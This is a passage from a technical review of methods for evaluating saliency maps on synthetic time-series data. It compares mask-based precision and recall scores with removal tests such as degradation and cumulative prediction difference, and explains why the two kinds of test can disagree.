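This classifier almost never makes a mistake, yet it gives two unmarked steps nearly as much weight as the two most important marked ones.

Recurrent networks can also fail by weighting late time steps too heavily. A simple stand-in for such a network adds all 50 variables to a running total at each step, and the total shrinks by 10% between steps. By the end of the series, an input from step 25 has only 7% of the weight of an input from step 50. On the Middle layout with Gaussian noise, this model is also almost never wrong, because so many cells carry the signal, but only 20% of its total weight is on marked cells, which make up 36% of the grid.

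For each of these models, the table shows the scores for a map of the absolute values of its exact weights. All scores are calculated from the threshold definition.

| Accurate model | AUP | AUR | AUPRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 3 of 20 identical signals | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Best classifier, autoregressive background | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Running total that forgets 10% per step | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

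None of these maps is wrong about its model. The last one has an AUP far below the chance level of 0.36, much like the plain LSTMs in the earlier section on planted signals. The LSTMs' low scores may therefore describe those networks correctly.

### Shortcuts left by the data generator

Baer warns that generating the data can introduce unintended differences between the classes, such as different signal statistics, and that a network may learn these instead of the planted signal.

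Standardisation can create such a shortcut. In one dataset by Baer and colleagues, each series is Gaussian noise with one stretch raised by 2. The stretch lasts 30 of the 150 time steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1. They standardise the series before training, and their remark that zero then equals the sample mean suggests they standardise each series separately. If so, a longer raised stretch pushes the rest of the series further down. The unmarked steps would average about −0.31 in class 0 and −0.57 in class 1, and these averages would vary by only 0.02 to 0.03 between series of the same class. A classifier could then tell the classes apart almost perfectly from the unmarked steps alone.

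Both networks tested on this dataset were 100% accurate, but the normalised AUPRC of their saliency maps (where chance is 0) averaged only 0.09 for class 0 and 0.01 for class 1. Baer and colleagues suggest that the methods highlight the points where the level changes and miss the stretch between them. Alternatively, the networks may have used the background level. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

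Even without standardisation, the mask for this dataset would be incomplete. The early end of the raised stretch identifies a class 0 series, and the evidence for that early end is in the unmarked steps after it.

### Rawal's objection to a fixed mask

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object to any test that compares explanations with one fixed answer per input, because the right explanation may change when the model does. Such tests violate a requirement they call "model relativism". Their paper is about tabular data, but they consider the violations especially common with images, where researchers often count an explanation as good if it highlights the "correct" region, whether or not the model used that region.

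Baer applies the objection to synthetic time series and reports the usual reply, that a highly accurate model probably relies on the planted signal if that signal is the only information that separates the classes.

The reply is partly right, because without a shortcut, a network that ignored every marked input could do no better than chance. Accuracy above chance therefore shows that the network uses some of the marked inputs, but not that it uses most of them, which AUR assumes. It also doesn't rule out heavy weights on unmarked inputs, as the last two models in the table show, so AUP can mislead too.

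Miró-Nicolau and colleagues try to meet the objection by measuring the ground truth on the model itself. They generate data from separate components, remove one component at a time, and record how much the model's output changes. Because the data are synthetic, they can remove a component without leaving artefacts. They extend the approach of FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds with removable beaks and wings, to black-and-white images, tables and time series.

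This bases the answer on the model, but it misses redundant inputs, as feature occlusion does. If a network needs any three of 20 signals and has all 20, every signal gets an importance of 0. Removing larger groups would reveal the dependence, but someone would have to choose the groups.

### Steep accuracy drops with low precision

Removal tests measure only how the model's output changes when the map's highest-ranked inputs are removed, so they don't need a mask. If mask scores and removal tests both measured how well a map describes its model, the same maps should usually score well on both.

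In their 2020 benchmark, Ismail and colleagues report that the methods with the steepest drop in accuracy had the lowest precision and recall in most cases. For the temporal convolutional network, their main table lists AUP next to the area under the accuracy curve, which is smaller when the drop is steeper.

| Method | AUP, Middle Box | Accuracy area, Middle Box | AUP, Moving Box | Accuracy area, Moving Box |
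|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.328 | 64.9 | 0.229 | 95.4 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 68.3 | 0.288 | 94.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 64.0 | 0.247 | 92.9 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.381 | 62.2 | 0.326 | 84.0 |

The rescaled gradient is best by both measures on both datasets. On Middle Box, the two measures put the other three methods in opposite orders. On Moving Box, which of the three is best differs by measure, but DeepSHAP beats the plain gradient by both.

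Redundancy can explain part of the conflict. Suppose a network averages all 900 marked cells of the Middle layout equally, and a map ranks those cells first. The network is still right 99.9% of the time after the test replaces 810 of them with noise, so a perfect map can produce a nearly flat accuracy curve.

The cut-offs may also contribute, since they are based on a share of the map's total saliency, not on a number of inputs. At the 50% level, the test removes 100 inputs for a map whose scores halve every 100 ranks, but 1,250 for a completely flat map. The flat map can cause a steeper drop because the test removes more of the series.

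For LSTMs, Ismail and colleagues found no clear difference between the accuracy curves of real saliency maps and random ones. They take this to mean that LSTMs are very hard to interpret with any saliency method. Another possible explanation comes from the running-total model, which gives the most weight to late steps that contain only noise. Replacing those steps with fresh noise changes the output but not the accuracy, so a faithful map would do worse than a random one. Measuring the change in the output would avoid this problem.

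### When the two tests favour different classes

Baer and colleagues designed an experiment to compare the two kinds of test. They planted one of four patterns (a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend) at a random position in series of 150 steps. The pattern was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0 in four datasets, and lasted twice as long in the other four. They trained two convolutional architectures, ResNet and InceptionTime, and explained 300 test series per dataset with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and feature occlusion.

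Each map received two scores, normalised AUPRC and a degradation score from a removal test. The test replaces time steps one by one with either zeros or Gaussian noise, starting with the highest-ranked step in one run and the lowest-ranked in the other. Each run replaces as many steps as the planted pattern contains. The degradation score is the average difference in the network's confidence between the two runs. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when replacing the highest-ranked steps first lowers confidence more.

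Normalised AUPRC was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. Averaged over networks and methods, normalised AUPRC was 0.22 for class 0 and 0.53 for class 1 for sine waves of different strength, and 0.22 and 0.47 for pulses of different length. Baer and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between the two scores for each dataset and class, which ranged from −0.18 to 0.291.

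The occlusion results on sine waves of different strength show that the conflict depends on the network. Each cell gives the value for class 0, then class 1.

| Network | Normalised AUPRC | Degradation score, noise | Degradation score, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.308, 0.681 | 0.334, 0.229 | 0.561, 0.231 |
| InceptionTime | 0.219, 0.681 | 0.261, 0.434 | 0.417, 0.428 |

The two tests favour opposite classes for ResNet but the same class for InceptionTime, although both networks have the same data and saliency method. How well the maps match the mask cannot explain this difference, because AUPRC in class 1 is 0.681 for both networks.

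A likely cause is that a two-class network has to assign a series with no signal to one of its classes. If ResNet assigns such a series to class 1, removing the signal from a class 1 series cannot lower the network's confidence much, however good the map is. The degradation score would then depend on which class the network assigns when there is no signal, as well as on the map. Reporting the network's output for pure background noise would test this explanation.

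Baer and colleagues conclude that removal tests do not reliably show whether a map has found the planted pattern. They also acknowledge that their use of the mask assumes a good map covers the whole pattern, while a network may need only a few points of it. Their evidence concerns AUPRC, not AUP or AUR. AUP and AUR can differ from the degradation score for another reason, because that score depends only on the ranking of the time steps and they do not.

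### Altered inputs unlike the training data

Accuracy may drop because the altered series differ from those the network saw in training, rather than because information was lost.

The altered series differ from the training series because their blocks have holes, whereas every training series contains a complete block. Ismail and colleagues argue that drawing the replacements from the background process keeps the test data like the training data, but this is true only of individual background cells.

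To address this, Turbé and colleagues include damaged series in the training data. For each batch, they replace a random share of the series, between 0 and 80%, with Gaussian noise in blocks of up to seven steps. The removal test uses the same kind of noise, so the network has already learned to handle it. With this training, removing the inputs marked by Shapley value sampling caused the largest drop in the network's output in eight of nine combinations of dataset and architecture.

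The remedy does not work on a network that is already trained, and it changes what a network learns. Training that often removes most of a series favors using every copy of the signal. This makes the assumption behind AUR more plausible, but it also makes the network less sensitive to the removal of any one part.

Turbé and colleagues also checked whether the sizes of the saliency scores match the effects of replacing inputs. If they do, replacing inputs that hold 10% of the positive saliency should produce about 10% of the total drop in the network's score. No method showed this match consistently, and they conclude that saliency scores work more as a ranking than as measured contributions. This is a reason to be cautious about AUP and AUR, which depend on the sizes of the scores.

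An alternative is to retrain the network on the damaged data. Turbé and colleagues object that the new network may use different time steps, so the result describes the information in the data rather than the original network. In *TimeSliver*, Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) use a test of this kind on real data. They keep only the highest-ranked time steps, retrain, and measure the area under the curve of accuracy against how many steps they keep.

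Integrated Gradients came second of 13 methods in this test on sleep recordings, scoring 83.2 against 74.1 for TimeX++. On audio clips, it scored 63.7, below the random baseline of 67.9. On the planted signals of SeqComb-UV, its AUPRC was 0.36, against 0.85 for TimeX++ and 0.23 for random scores. The tests used different data, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but a method's rank on planted signals was a poor predictor of its rank on the sleep recordings.

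Rawal and colleagues show that unrealistic inputs can make a test give wrong results. They used models that decide credit or criminal-justice cases by a protected attribute, such as race. Earlier researchers had modified these models to behave differently on the artificial inputs that explanation methods generate. Two measures based on altering inputs should have ranked explanations that named the protected attribute above those that didn't, but they failed to in 10 of 20 checks.

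Rawal and colleagues propose a test called AXE that uses only real examples. It takes the top-ranked inputs, finds the examples most similar on those inputs alone, and checks whether the model's outputs for those examples predict its output for the case in question. AXE passed all ten of its checks, but it would not solve the redundancy problem. If 20 inputs carry the same signal, each predicts the output about equally well, so AXE would accept any of them, including the 17 the network ignores.

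### Contributions that cancel

Removing several inputs at once creates another problem when some raise the prediction and others lower it, because their effects can cancel. Suppose the two most important inputs change a probability by +0.3 and −0.3, and two minor ones change it by +0.05 each. If the effects add up, removing the two important inputs leaves the prediction unchanged, while removing the minor ones changes it by 0.1, so a map that ranks the minor inputs first scores better on the test.

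Jang and colleagues show the effect with Integrated Gradients on a network that predicts deaths in hospital. When they ranked points by absolute score and masked the top 10%, 97.4% of predictions stayed the same. This fell to 85.5% when they kept the signs, so that the top points all pushed the prediction in the same direction. The signed ranking did better than any recent method in the comparison, although it used the same Integrated Gradients scores as the absolute ranking.

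Their alternative, cumulative prediction difference (CPD), removes points one at a time and adds up the changes:

CPD = Σ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁

Here xₖ is the series with the k highest-ranked points removed, F gives the probabilities of all classes, and the double bars mean the sum of absolute differences over the classes. In the example, the changes in one probability add up to 0.6 for the important inputs and 0.1 for the minor ones. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, removes the lowest-ranked points first, so a smaller total is better.

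CPD reverses the result for Integrated Gradients, which scores 0.342 with absolute values and 0.248 with signed values. But Jang and colleagues warn that a method can inflate its CPD score by alternating between positive and negative points. CPD also doesn't make the altered series more realistic.

This paper reports AUP and AUR alongside a removal measure, unlike the experiment on class differences. The table shows six of the 11 methods on Switch-Feature, a synthetic dataset. TIMING is the paper's own method. Extrmask and ContraLSP learn masks, as Dynamask does.

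| Method | CPD | AUP | AUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.208 | 0.926 | 0.434 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.196 | 0.918 | 0.433 |
| LIME | 0.195 | 0.949 | 0.391 |
| Extrmask | 0.174 | 0.978 | 0.745 |
| ContraLSP | 0.158 | 0.970 | 0.851 |
| Dynamask | 0.069 | 0.362 | 0.754 |

Extrmask and ContraLSP match the mask best, but the inputs that TIMING and Integrated Gradients pick out have more effect on the prediction. Across all 11 methods, CPD has a rank correlation of 0.29 with AUP and −0.55 with AUR, calculated from the published scores.

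The same calculation for eight methods on State, the dataset in which the relevant variable switches, gives 0.98 with AUP and −0.26 with AUR. The methods are two versions of occlusion, GradientSHAP, DeepLIFT, LIME, FIT, Dynamask and Extrmask. On both datasets, AUP agrees with CPD much better than AUR does. This may be partly because CPD was measured by masking only 10% of the points, so it depends mostly on the top of the ranking, as AUP does. AUR depends on the scores of all the marked inputs.

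These numbers come from a few methods, and a method's score can differ a lot between papers. Dynamask has an AUP of 0.335 on State here, about what random scores would get if a third of the inputs are relevant, but Crabbé and van der Schaar reported 0.88 for the same test.

### Interpreting agreement and disagreement

A removal test measures whether the prediction depends on the highlighted inputs, and comparing them with a mask measures whether they contain the signal. The table lists possible causes of each combination of results.

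| Match with the mask | Effect of removal | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Strong | The map finds the signal, and the network depends on it |
| Good | Weak | Copies of the signal remain, contributions cancel, or the network gives the same answer without any signal |
| Poor | Strong | The network uses a shortcut or a small part of the signal, or the altered inputs confuse it |
| Poor | Weak | The map is wrong, or the network weights noise and the test measures only accuracy |

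Of the four possible outcomes, a good score on both tests is the strongest evidence, because the tests have different weaknesses. The map may still be incomplete, since removing only some of the inputs a network uses can be enough to change its prediction. If the tests disagree, we can't tell from that alone which one is wrong.

An experimenter with synthetic data can narrow down the causes by testing the mask without a saliency map. One check is to replace all the marked inputs with background. If accuracy stays above chance, the network has a shortcut. Another is to replace the unmarked inputs with fresh background and record both the output and the accuracy, which would expose the running-total model. A third is to replace random portions of the marked inputs. If the output barely changes when only a tenth of them remain, the network doesn't need the full signal, and a low AUR is weak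 evidence that the map is wrong. All three checks can produce series unlike the training data, so they work best on a network trained with random damage.
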